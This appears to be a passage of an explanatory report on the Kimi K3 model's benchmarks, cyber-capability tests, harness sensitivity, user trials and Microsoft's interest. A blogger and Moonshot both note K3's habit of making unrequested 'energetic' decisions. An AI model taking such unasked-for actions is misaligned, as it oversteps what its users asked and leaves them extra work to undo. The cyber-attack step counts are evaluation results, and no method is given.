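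The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested K3 together, but only on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Network attacks and office projects both require an agent to work alone for a long time, but K3 was much further behind the leaders at hacking than on AA-Briefcase, where it came second. Its AA-Briefcase rank is therefore poor evidence of how well it does other kinds of long agent tasks.

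### How much the harness matters

All of K3's AA-Briefcase runs used one harness, Stirrup. *JFinBench* (2026), a test made from Japanese finance exams, shows how much the choice of harness can affect a score. The researchers ran each model three times in two general harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and in its developer's own software where possible.

| Harness | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2.6 |
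|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 86.1 | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 90.1 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Developer's own | 91.0 | 91.9 | 43.9 |

K3 was about 10 points behind Fable 5 in Terminus-2 but less than one point behind when each model ran in its own developer's software. About half of the reduction in the gap came from K3 scoring higher in Moonshot's software, and the rest came from Fable 5 scoring lower in Claude Code. K3's gain over K2.6 ranged from about 15 to 47 points.

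Moonshot lists sensitivity to the harness, the software that runs the model, among K3's limitations. It warns that the quality of K3's work may become very unstable if the harness doesn't give the model back its own earlier reasoning at each turn, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. K3's high score on AA-Briefcase suggests that Stirrup returned the reasoning properly, but an office's own software may not.

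### What people found when they used K3

A single user's trial can reveal behavior that a score doesn't show, but it can't settle which model is better, because the user picks the tasks and rarely repeats them. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, the blogger Philipp Dubach writes that he got used to K3's initial slowness and was satisfied enough to forget which model he was using.

Dubach still preferred Opus for difficult work, although K3 scored almost 200 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase. He wrote that Opus was better at handling ambiguity and knowing when to stop, and less likely to make "an energetic decision I did not ask for". Moonshot warned of this habit in K3 at the launch and advises users to set explicit limits in their instructions.

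A plausible explanation for the clash is that an agent on AA-Briefcase can't ask questions and is penalized for such decisions only if a check catches a mistake. Dubach was available to answer questions, and an unrequested decision gave him extra work. He was also programming rather than preparing reports, so his preference may not apply to office work.

ifeng's *Kimi K3实测* (2026), a hands-on test on a Chinese news site, is a closer match to office work. The reviewer gave K3 28 records about the use of several AI services, a style guide and a logo, and asked for an interactive dashboard. K3 calculated the overall success rate correctly by giving busy days more weight. A simple average of the daily rates would have been wrong. If 99 percent of 1,000 requests succeed one day and 90 percent of 100 succeed the next, the overall rate is 98.2 percent, but the simple average is 94.5 percent.

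However, K3 left out the date and provider filters that the reviewer had asked for. It included a model filter, but using it didn't update the headline figures. In another task, a simulation of people leaving a burning building, K3 got the movement of people and smoke right but omitted three of the requested controls. Similarly, on AA-Briefcase it usually produced substantial work but missed about half of the requirements. In these two tasks, the requirements were in the request itself, so a failure to search for them can't explain why K3 missed them.

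Large numbers of people have also judged K3's web designs on Code Arena, where developers choose between two pages that different models built from the same request. K3 debuted in first place with a rating of 1679, ahead of Fable 5 with 1631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1618, according to ifeng. Yet on AA-Briefcase, judge models rated K3's presentation far below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Code Arena's voters were people who saw only web pages, whereas AA-Briefcase consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. K3 may be better at designing websites than at formatting business documents.

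### Microsoft's interest in K3

In July, several news outlets repeated a report from The Information, a technology publication, that Microsoft was considering K3 for Copilot, its AI assistant. According to TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly evaluates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Copilot* (2026), Microsoft was testing whether K3 could handle some requests that then went to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It estimated that this could save up to $600 million a year, but had not made a final decision.

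Chang (2026), in *Microsoft evaluates Kimi K3 for Copilot to lower inference costs*, added that Microsoft had begun offering K3 on Azure, its cloud service. That article probably drew on the same report, so it is weak confirmation.

Microsoft might save money by using K3 in Copilot, even though K3 cost more per task than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase. Many Copilot requests are probably much shorter than an AA-Briefcase project, and K3 was cheaper than Opus 4.8 on the shorter tasks of the July Intelligence Index. Microsoft could also run the open weights on its own machines instead of paying Moonshot's prices. Its interest suggests that K3 looked good enough for some requests at a lower cost, but not that it did the work as well as the models it might replace.

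TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on 30 July that Microsoft Azure customers could use K3 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. This made K3 easier for large companies to buy, but the announcement did not indicate how many did so or what they used it for.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also offered K3 in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. It will remove K3, Fable 5 and four other models on 14 December, according to KIberblick's *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (2026). Because six models are being removed together, the decision doesn't show that K3 in particular had disappointed users. GitHub has named a replacement for each of the other five, but not for K3.
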